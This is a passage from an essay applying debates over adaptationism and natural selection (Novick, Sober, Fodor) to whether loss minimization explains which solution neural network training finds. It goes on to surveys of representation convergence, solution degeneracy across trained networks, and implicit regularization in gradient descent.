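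Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, thinks this division hides what unifies the position. "Why did this trait evolve?" contains many contrastive questions. Selection may explain why this trait evolved rather than other available variants, but it can't explain why this trait evolved rather than variants that never arose, because selection only works on variants that exist. Many biologists would accept a claim limited to available variants, including those who think that development explains much of an organism's form. Novick argues that a position deserves the name adaptationism only if it adds that the questions that selection can answer are the important ones. That is explanatory adaptationism, so on this view there is only one kind.

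Novick concedes that the argument has the form of a "No True Scotsman", since it doesn't count a claim as an explanation if the claim is too weak to exclude its rivals. The diagnosis can still be useful to someone who doubts that "explanation" should be used so strictly. People who say that a solution is explained because it lowered the loss have answered why training produced it rather than a bad network. They then treat that answer as covering every other comparison, including why training produced this solution rather than an equally good one. No evidence could justify that step, because it is a judgment about which questions count.

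### Traits that always come together

So far A and B have been whole solutions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related problem about the traits of a single organism. In *Why pigs don't have wings*, published in the London Review of Books, he argued that selection has to act on creatures, because creatures are what live and die, but biologists use it to explain traits. With Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini he later argued that if two traits always occur together in a population, there cannot be selection for one and not the other, because the same creatures survive either way. They concluded that there can be no evolutionary theory of adaptation.

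Sober replied that this would make even experiments to find out which trait is being selected futile, and he rejected Fodor's premises for that reason. His best-known illustration is a toy containing balls of several sizes, with layers that have smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls are all green and no others are, so when the toy is shaken, only green balls reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, because only size affects whether a ball gets through the holes. A small ball painted red would still fall through.

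I think of the reply as having two requirements, and it's worth checking them against networks.

Someone could change one trait without changing the other, and something in the process reacts to that change, as the holes react to size but not to colour.

The lamp with three switches shows where the second requirement fails. Two rules, "the lamp follows the first switch" and "the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up", fit both examples the learner saw. Adding an example with the first two switches up would give one of the rules a higher loss, because the rules disagree there. Without that example, their losses are equal, because the loss depends only on a model's answers to the training examples. Fodor's conclusion seems too strong for evolution, where Sober's reply is a good one, but a narrow version of it is right about the loss. If two rules agree on every training example, training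 cannot have favoured one of them *for* its effect on the loss, though something else in the procedure might still favour it.

### Single networks and populations of networks

According to Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, Sober also argued that selection can explain why a population consists of organisms with opposable thumbs, but not why an individual organism has the traits it does rather than different ones. Sober compared this to a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why any one child can.

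Karen Neander disagreed, on the grounds that selection is cumulative. What selection keeps in one generation is the starting point for the next round of variation, so it affects which complex traits can arise, not just which ones survive. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, rejects Sober's argument for a different reason. He thinks it relies on a faulty test of when one fact is relevant to explaining another, and notes that if it were sound, what selection can explain would depend on whether an organism could have had a different origin. Sober's side still has a fair point, because one defense of using selection to explain individual traits assumes that whatever explains why an organism exists also explains each of its traits. The paper gives a counterexample in which, on that assumption, a person could explain having a thumb by saying that their ancestors did well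 because they had an appendix.

Selection sorts organisms, while gradient descent changes the weights of one network, with each step starting from the result of the last. This makes training closer to Neander's picture than to the classroom example. So nothing in general prevents us from explaining a single network's traits by the fall in its loss. But Neander's point doesn't explain why training reaches one equal-loss solution rather than another, because in the table above the loss reductions accumulate in exactly the same way in both runs.

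Sober's limit applies more directly when a developer trains twenty networks from different random starts and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Because the developer is selecting among finished networks by comparing their losses, even a tiny difference can decide the outcome. This selection explains why the network in use has a lower loss than the other nineteen, but not why its training led to those weights. If two networks tie for the lowest loss, the developer's rule doesn't determine which one to keep.

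### Loss together with constraints

The most promising way to defend loss as an explanation is to add conditions to it. Orzack and Sober let a biologist count developmental constraints as part of the problem that selection solves, and then ask whether the trait is the best of those the organism could have had. Similarly, one could say that A has the lowest loss among the solutions that this architecture could reach from this starting point. With enough conditions, only A is left, and loss seems sufficient to explain the choice.

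Lipton gives the example of a car belching black smoke. Someone could give you a complete explanation, with all the laws and conditions that together guarantee the smoke, and you still wouldn't know what to fix, because many of those conditions are also needed for the car to run normally. You wanted to know why the car is smoking rather than running as it should. Similarly, a list of conditions that guarantees solution A doesn't show why training selected A rather than B if most of those conditions, including the loss, would have held for B as well.

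The loss is still needed to explain the result, as the two-weight model shows. Every step of gradient descent moves the weights by a multiple of (1, 2), so a run that starts at (0, 0) stays on the line of those multiples, which includes (0.5, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 4). The only point on that line with zero loss is (1, 2). The loss therefore explains why training ended at (1, 2) rather than at (0.5, 1) or (2, 4), and the starting point explains why it ended there rather than at (3, 1).

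## How far networks with the same loss differ

The argument about A and B matters in practice only if networks with the same loss differ in ways people care about. Some researchers think good networks mostly don't. In their view, a demanding task leaves so few ways to succeed that separately trained networks end up working similarly and differ only in trivial details, such as the order of their neurons.

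### Harder tasks, fewer mechanisms

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that trained networks resemble the visual system because both face the same hard problem, and hard problems have few solutions. They start from the finding that networks trained only to name the objects in photographs predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual system about as well as, or better than, models fitted directly to recordings from those neurons. Untrained networks do much worse, and so do layers matched to the wrong brain area.

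Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. The solutions to the harder task are then a subset of the solutions to the easier one. They call this the contravariance principle and admit that it is a tautology. Telling two geometric shapes apart on a gray background is easy in this sense, and sorting real photographs into 1,000 categories is hard. How tightly a particular task constrains its solutions is an empirical question. If a task has many scattered solutions, they write, the one we observe is mostly an accident of history.

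A smaller set of solutions also need not be more uniform. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 differ from each other by about 3.7 on average. Keeping only 1 and 10 shrinks the set to a fifth of its size but raises the average difference to 9.

Researchers who study circuits, small groups of neurons that together carry out one step of a network's computation, make a similar claim on a finer scale. Their claim, called universality, is that different networks form the same circuits. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence for this. Image networks of many designs develop edge detectors in their first layers, and one group found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a single learned linear layer.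 If the combined network works well, the two networks represent images compatibly at the join. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) did this with networks trained on different image collections and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues go further and propose that networks trained on different data with different objectives, even some trained on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

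They tested this by comparing which inputs two networks treat as similar. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar lists are neighbours. If two networks agree on three of an image's ten nearest neighbours, the score for that image is 0.3. The networks' alignment is the average score over all images, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more aligned with each other than those that did poorly. Huh and colleagues then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and compared neighbours again. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. But the alignment reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a major difference.

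They also prove a convergence result for an idealized world. Suppose that training rewards a network for telling pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the lowest loss comes from an embedding $f$ with

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

The left side multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures their similarity. The fraction on the right is how often $x_a$ appears near $x_b$ divided by how often it appears in general, and $c$ is a constant. If pictures and sentences record the same events one-to-one, these frequencies are the same for both, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarities.

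In this proof the loss explains the convergence, because an embedding with different similarities would have a higher loss. The result covers only the final embedding, though, since the loss does not depend on how the earlier layers arrive at it. Real observations are also not one-to-one. For example, Huh and colleagues note that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to put into a picture. They found that longer, more detailed captions raised the alignment between language and vision models, as expected if missing information accounts for part of the gap.

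Later work disputes what alignment scores mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the network and the inputs researchers run through it, so the networks alone are unlikely to account for the alignment. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this challenge to an old philosophical problem about what determines the content of a representation, and warns that similar internal structure may reflect a spurious correlation.

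### One function, many hidden layers

The strongest evidence that networks with the same loss differ comes from a case that can be solved completely. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, which compute $W_2W_1x$ from an input $x$. They derive a formula that gives every pair of weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with the lowest possible loss. The formula holds for any data and any method of finding the weights.

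One way to change a network without changing its loss is to multiply $W_1$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and $W_2$ by its inverse. The two changes cancel in the output, but the activity in the hidden layer is different. The table shows three networks with two hidden neurons. All of them output 1 for the input $u = (1, 0)$ and 2 for the input $v = (0, 1)$, so they agree on every other input too.

| Network | Hidden activity for $u$ | Hidden activity for $v$ | Outgoing weights | Sum of squares |
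|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 7 |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) | 103 |
| Third | (0.67, 0) | (1.34, 0) | (1.50, 0) | 4.5 |

Someone who recorded the hidden neurons of the first network would conclude that it treats $u$ and $v$ as unrelated, since their activity patterns are at right angles. In the second network, the patterns point in almost the same direction. The networks' outputs, on any input, would not show which of these two representations a network uses.

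The last column is the sum of the squared hidden activities and squared outgoing weights. Braun and colleagues prove that this sum determines how much the loss rises when small random errors are added to the weights. The second network is fragile because its outgoing weight of 10 magnifies any error in the hidden neuron that feeds it. No solution has a lower sum than the third network, whose hidden activity reflects the task, with $v$ twice as far from zero as $u$ because its answer is twice as large.

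If a solution only has to fit the data, its hidden activity can follow almost any pattern. For a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues chose a solution whose hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant. But all solutions that best withstand errors in the weights share one table of similarities between inputs, determined by the training data. Solutions with the smallest total weights also share a single table, generally a different one.

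In these linear networks, good performance on new data doesn't guarantee a sensible hidden layer, because error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't guarantee one either, because it also depends only on that product.

Braun and colleagues also show how common ways of comparing networks go wrong. One method measures how well a linear formula can predict the activity in one network from the activity in another. In their simulations, the result depended mostly on the kind of solution the activity came from, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Free-form activity could accurately predict the activity of a network with a different function, while task-shaped activity predicted free-form activity badly even when both networks computed the same function. The method is therefore an unreliable test of whether two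 networks share a function.

Nobody has a complete formula for the equally good solutions of nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues altered a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits. They made its hidden activity on 1,024 images form a picture of two elephants without changing its answer on any training image.

They had to build the elephants deliberately. When the digit network was trained in the ordinary way from small starting weights, its hidden activity followed the digit classes. Their results show which solutions exist, but give little evidence about which ones training reaches.

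### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the solutions training finds on a problem small enough to analyze in detail. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 59, where the count starts again at 0 after 58, as on a clock with 59 hours.

Many of the trained networks place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues found two procedures that use this arrangement. In one, the Clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the hour at the resulting angle. This requires multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. Transformers can do this with attention, which computes from the inputs how much weight each of them gets.

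In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3, 12 + 1 and 5 + 8 all equal 1, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, and ReLU neurons can do that without multiplication. The algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

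This difference leaves a trace in the scores that the network gives to each candidate answer $c$ for the sum of $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a network whose attention they had replaced with a constant. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with only one circle kept and 91.4 percent with all three. The circles have different spacings, so each gives a strong signal for pairs where the others are weak. The full network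 made no mistakes.

Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, varying the strength of attention from none to full. Clock dominated when attention was strong and Pizza when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved toward stronger attention as the networks got wider. The architecture therefore often explains which of the two algorithms a network learns. Many networks used neither algorithm in its clean form, and Zhong and colleagues left these largely unexplained. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent.

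The Clock and Pizza networks were matched by accuracy, not loss, so they may differ slightly in loss even when both answer every sum correctly. The two algorithms also may not really be different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, about four apart in one of the groups examined, and groups with other spacings rule out the wrong ones. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires distinguishing the two algorithms, because removing circles hurt the Pizza network but left the Clock network's accuracy unchanged.

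### Fifty runs of the same task

The direct way to measure how much solutions differ is to train the same network many times. Researchers have done this most systematically with recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, feeding their hidden activity back in each time. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained on one task fall into a handful of types, and that tests beyond the training range help to tell them apart. In a two-neuron network, the type could be traced to the starting connections. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the neurons that produce one slow rhythm stayed largely separate from the rest in every run, while other internal structure varied.

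Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this on a larger scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random starts for each condition. The tasks were to remember the last signal on each of several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a sine wave of a given frequency, and keep track of a position from speed and direction. They stopped training soon after the loss fell below a threshold for the task. Final losses varied between starts by 1 to 18 percent of their average, but this variation did not follow the differences they were studying.

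They measured the spread in three ways:

- **Weights.** The distance between two networks' recurrent weights, after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible.
- **Dynamics.** The difference between the rules by which the hidden activity moves from one step to the next. Huang and colleagues fit a linear rule to each network's activity and compare the rules after allowing for rotation.
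- **Behaviour.** The standard deviation of the networks' errors on trials twice as long as the training trials, or, in the comparison task, with the delay doubled.

Comparing two halves of each network's activity tested whether the dynamics measure produced spurious differences. The distances between halves were about a tenth of those between separately trained networks, so the differences between networks were real by this measure. The table shows how each change affected the spread.

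| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | less spread | more spread | less spread |
| Stronger feature learning | less spread | more spread | more spread |
| Larger network | less spread | less spread | less spread |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | less spread | less spread | less spread |

Feature learning means that training reshapes the network's internal features instead of mostly reusing the random ones it started with.

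Huang and colleagues present the first row as support for the contravariance principle. It does support the principle for dynamics and behaviour, but the weights show the opposite trend. Cao and Yamins defined the dispersion of solutions partly by how variable the parameter settings are, so by their own definition the weight result counts against the principle, at least for the solutions that training finds. The feature-learning row shows that comparing only internal workings can mislead. Those networks had more similar dynamics on the training task, but their errors on longer trials varied more and, in three of the four tasks, were larger on average.

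A different measure of similarity might have produced a different table. When Huang and colleagues compared hidden activity as a set of separate snapshots, ignoring how one state leads to the next, the four changes no longer had uniform effects. They argue that snapshots are the wrong thing to compare in a recurrent network, which is plausible, but whether networks count as "more alike" always depends on what is compared. The tasks are also tiny next to those of a language model, and the networks had at most 512 hidden units.

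### Why larger networks agree more

Cao and Yamins expected smaller networks to be more constrained, and advised modellers to use networks just large enough for the task. Huh and colleagues expected networks to become more alike as they grow. Huang and colleagues' results support the second prediction, provided that the strength of feature learning is held constant across network sizes. Without that control, larger recurrent networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, and their dynamics can become less alike.

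This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks agree because few solutions exist. A larger network can do everything a smaller one can, for instance by leaving the extra neurons idle, so enlarging a network adds solutions without removing any. Yet the larger networks were more similar after training. Huh and colleagues partly concede the point, since they attribute convergence in part to larger networks having a stronger simplicity bias, a tendency to favour simple functions. Without that bias, they argue, a large network could fit the data with a needlessly complicated representation.

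Ordinary training also seems to miss solutions that the network could reach. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) added a penalty for resembling networks from earlier runs and found solutions that standard training had missed, some of which did better on unfamiliar inputs. So low loss can't explain why ordinary runs agree with each other, either.

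## The view that training minimizes an implicit objective

The argument about solutions A and B assumes that training minimizes only the loss. But among solutions with equal loss, training may also minimize a second quantity, called an implicit objective because nobody put it into the loss. In that case, A and B were not tied overall, and training reached A because it had the lowest value of the implicit objective.

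Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, asked which quantities different training methods implicitly minimize. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, compares this idea with ordinary regularization, in which a developer who wants small weights can add a penalty $g$ to the loss $f$ and minimize $f + \lambda g$. Implicit regularization is the idea that an algorithm lowers $g$ even though $g$ is not added to the loss. Josz notes that the idea has no formal definition, so the case for it has to come from particular results.

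### The solution nearest the start

In the model with two weights and one data point, every gradient is a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at the solution (1, 2). The solutions form a line in the direction (2, −1), perpendicular to (1, 2), so each has the form (1, 2) + $s$(2, −1) and a squared norm of $5 + 5s^2$. This is smallest at $s = 0$, so gradient descent has found the solution with the smallest norm, the one closest to (0, 0).

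A run from (2, 0) can also add only multiples of (1, 2). Adding 0.6 times (1, 2) fits the data, so the run ends at (2.6, 1.2). The squares of these coordinates sum to 8.2, which is not the minimum, but the same right angle makes (2.6, 1.2) the solution nearest to (2, 0).

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, state the general result for linear models with any number of weights and examples. The loss must be lowest exactly when the prediction equals the target, as the squared error is. If gradient descent reaches zero loss, its final weights are

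$$w_\infty = \arg\min_w \|w - w_0\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } w \cdot x_n = y_n \text{ for every example } n$$

where $w_0$ is the starting point. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that the inputs span, and just one solution lies within reach. The step size makes no difference, and neither does the choice of random batches. From a start at zero, the result also survives momentum, the common practice of carrying over part of the previous step.

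Bartlett and colleagues point out that an ordinary penalty can lead to the same weights. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the two-weight loss moves its lowest point to $\frac{5}{5+\lambda}(1, 2)$. This is about (0.83, 1.67) when $\lambda = 1$ and about (0.998, 1.996) when $\lambda = 0.01$, and it approaches (1, 2) as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Someone who saw only the final weights could not tell whether the developer ran plain gradient descent from zero or added a vanishingly small penalty on large weights.

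Other algorithms minimize other quantities. Mirror descent applies the gradient step to a transformed copy of the weights. If the transformation is the logarithm, each step multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. From a start at (1, 1), this version with small steps ends at about (1.35, 1.82), while gradient descent from the same start ends at (1.4, 1.8). Gunasekar and colleagues proved that mirror descent ends at the solution with the smallest Bregman divergence from the start,

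$$D_\psi(w, w_0) = \psi(w) - \psi(w_0) - \nabla\psi(w_0)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

where $\psi$ is the function whose gradient gives the transformation. With $\psi = \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ the divergence is half the squared distance, and the theorem reduces to the one for gradient descent. For some other algorithms the quantity one would expect is not minimized even when the steps are infinitely small.

Results for nonlinear networks are narrower. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, studied networks that square each hidden neuron's weighted sum. The weight settings that give zero loss form a continuous family, and training selects the one closest to the random starting weights. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) gives a less exact result for ReLU networks whose training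 inputs are orthogonal. Training from nearly zero weights ends at a solution that does not have the smallest possible norm, but its squared norm grows with the number of examples at the same rate as the smallest possible squared norm.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The logistic loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, with $y = 1$ for "yes" and $y = -1$ for "no". A bigger score on the correct side always lowers the loss, so once the classifier gets every example right, training keeps enlarging the weights without limit. The answers depend only on the direction of the weights, and many directions can fit the same training data perfectly.

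Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

where $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it stops mattering. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the smallest one that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Geometrically, it puts the boundary between "yes" and "no" as far as possible from the nearest examples, and this distance is the margin. The theorem requires data that some linear classifier can separate, a small enough fixed step size, and a smooth, decreasing loss with an exponential tail like that of the logistic loss. It holds for any starting point.

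Because the loss has an exponential tail, each example late in training pushes on the weights with a strength of roughly $e^{-\text{score}}$. If two correctly classified examples have scores of 10 and 12, the first pushes about 7 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 20 and 24, and the first pushes about 55 times as hard. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights.

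The weights approach their final direction very slowly. After $t$ steps, the loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance from the final direction typically falls like $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why continued training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

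The measure of size that training implicitly minimizes depends on the algorithm. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with the answer "yes". The table compares gradient descent with signed gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each slope and so moves every weight by the same amount, and coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

| Algorithm | Quantity minimized, with the score kept at 1 or more | Final direction | Answer for the new input (3, −2) |
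|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sum of squared weights | (1, 2) | No |
| Signed gradient descent | Largest absolute weight | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | (0, 1) | No |

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends such results to optimizers used to train large language models. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update acts equally strongly in all directions. Gronich and Vardi tie Adam to the margin measured by the largest single parameter, and Muon to the margin measured by the spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch an input.

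These theorems are weaker than Soudry's. They assume that the learning rate decays and that the direction of the parameters converges, and the main results require smooth activation functions, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. They also guarantee only that the final direction satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem. A best solution must meet these conditions, but in a nonlinear network other points can meet them too. So a network might end at a point that no small change improves, even though a much wider margin is available elsewhere.

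Adam's implied quantity can also depend on a tiny constant in its formula that prevents division by zero. Earlier work kept this constant in the analysis and found that a version of Adam maximized the same margin as gradient descent, because the constant came to dominate as the gradients shrank toward zero. Gronich and Vardi leave the constant out because it is usually negligible during real training. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines when Muon's bias toward a wide spectral margin disappears.

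### Matrices and the nuclear-norm conjecture

Parameterizing a model's weights differently can change the implicit objective even if the algorithm stays the same. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues studied the problem of recovering a matrix from too few measurements. In one experiment, the hidden matrix was 50 × 50 and had rank 2, meaning that all its rows were combinations of two of them. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, and they took 300 measurements. Gradient descent on the entries fitted the measurements but recovered the matrix badly. They then wrote the matrix as a product $X = UU^\top$, which still allowed every candidate matrix, and ran gradient descent on $U$ from a start near zero. This recovered the hidden matrix well.

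The solutions had a low nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. Matrices with a low nuclear norm tend to have low rank. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that as the step size and the starting values shrink to zero, gradient descent on $U$ ends at the matrix with the lowest nuclear norm among all those that fit the measurements. They proved this for measurements described by matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them does not matter.

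The two-weight model gives a simple version. Suppose $w_1 = u_1^2$ and $w_2 = u_2^2$, and training adjusts $u_1$ and $u_2$. Relative to its current size, the second weight now grows twice as fast as the first, so the gap between them widens. If both weights start at 0.0001 and the steps are tiny, the model ends at about (0.016, 2.49). As the starting weights shrink toward zero, the final weights approach (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of any fitting pair of nonnegative weights. On the new input (1, 0), this model predicts nearly 0, provided the weights start very small, whereas the original version predicts 1.

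The conjecture is false in general. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) constructs a four-by-four matrix with six known entries. One way of filling in the rest has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, and another has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal start ends at the rank-1 matrix. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) had found experimentally that training tends toward low rank, and that it reaches the lowest nuclear norm only when enough entries are known for the lowest-rank and lowest-nuclear-norm solutions to coincide.

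One response is to replace the nuclear norm with rank as the implicit objective. Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists for replacing each failed adaptive explanation with another. This case is better than the ones they criticized, because the nuclear norm conjecture was precise enough for a single matrix to refute it. The rank hypothesis still needs its own proof, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) argues that no norm can serve as the implicit objective.

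### What finite steps add to the loss

The nuclear-norm conjecture assumes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated what the difference does. Gradient flow on a loss $E$, run for a time $h$, moves the parameters $\theta$ to

$$\theta - h\nabla E + \tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla E + \dots$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. One gradient descent step of size $h$ leaves out the last term shown. Because $H\nabla E$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla E\|^2$, the step lands almost exactly where gradient flow would land on a different loss:

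$$\tilde{E} = E + \tfrac{h}{4}\|\nabla E\|^2$$

So gradient descent behaves as if the loss included a penalty on steep slopes, and a larger step size strengthens the penalty. In the linear two-weight model, the penalty is a multiple of the loss, which fits the theorem that step size cannot affect where training ends in that model. Step size can affect where training ends in a model that multiplies its weights. Suppose such a model predicts $abx$ and is trained on the input 1 with the target 1, starting from $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss.

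| Step size | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | $a^2 + b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 2.02 | 0.50 | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 |

At a solution, $a^2 + b^2$ is also the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, so the larger steps reached a flatter solution. This happens because each step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - h^2r^2$, where $r = ab - 1$ is the current error. Gradient flow would leave $a^2 - b^2$ unchanged, while finite steps shrink it as long as the error is nonzero. All three models compute the same function, though, so this preference concerns only the parameters.

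Barrett and Dherin found the same tendency in networks that classify digits and photographs, where larger step sizes led to flatter solutions with lower test error. A larger step size might help for other reasons, so they also added the penalty to the loss explicitly while keeping the steps small, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose. Their formula is an approximation for moderate step sizes, and they derived it for gradient descent on the full data. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends the analysis to random batches.

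This penalty doesn't distinguish between zero-loss solutions, because the gradient is zero at each of them and so the penalty is too. Solutions A and B therefore have the same modified loss. Barrett and Dherin note that the original and modified losses share their global minima, and that the extra term matters because it changes the path training takes. For Adam, *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds a corresponding term that involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and this term typically works against reducing that sum.

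### Moving along the zero-loss surface

Ordinary SGD stops when every training example has zero loss, since the gradient on every batch is then zero. At each step, label-noise SGD adds a fresh random error, $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, to the target of every example in the batch, so the parameters keep changing even when the model fits the true targets.

In the product model, a noisy target keeps the error from staying at zero, so $a^2 - b^2$ keeps shrinking. With a step size of 0.1 and noise of 0.5, it shrinks by at least 0.25 percent per step on average. Starting from the solution (2.06, 0.49), it falls from 4 to less than 0.4 within 1,000 steps. The weights slide along the curve $ab = 1$ toward (1, 1), the flattest solution with positive weights, and then jitter around it.

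Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version. Label-noise SGD with step size $\eta$ and batch size $B$ reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point (where the slope is nearly zero) of

$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) \to \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 L(\theta) \ \text{ as } \eta \to 0$$

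The trace, written tr, adds up the curvatures of the loss in all directions. Jitter makes training respond to the average loss around a point. That average is higher in a narrow valley than in a wide one, so on average jitter pushes training toward places where the valley widens. Smaller batches and larger steps strengthen the effect, and large steps penalize the sharpest directions more than in proportion to their curvature.

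An earlier proof by Blanc and colleagues covered only movements too small to change a model's predictions. Damian and colleagues extended it to larger movements, assuming a smooth model and a step size below the point of instability. Their proof still guarantees only a stationary point of the combined score, which need not be the flattest solution overall. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) treats more general noise and finds that the movement takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps for a step size of $\eta$, or about 10,000 steps when $\eta = 0.01$.

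Flatness can affect what a model predicts. In the experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), label-noise SGD recovered the matrix with the lowest nuclear norm, while SGD without label noise ended with a much larger test error. Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier proposed the nuclear norm as the quantity that plain gradient descent implicitly minimizes.

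Josz uses normalized gradient descent, which needs no noise. It divides the gradient by its length, so the steps do not shrink as the loss flattens out. On the loss $(xy - 1)^2$, each step multiplies $x^2 - y^2$ by $1 - \alpha^2/(x^2 + y^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the step length. If $\alpha$ decreases slowly enough, training almost surely ends at one of the two flattest solutions, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Josz generalizes this to other quantities that gradient flow keeps constant but finite steps may gradually reduce.

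### A criterion in the place of fitness

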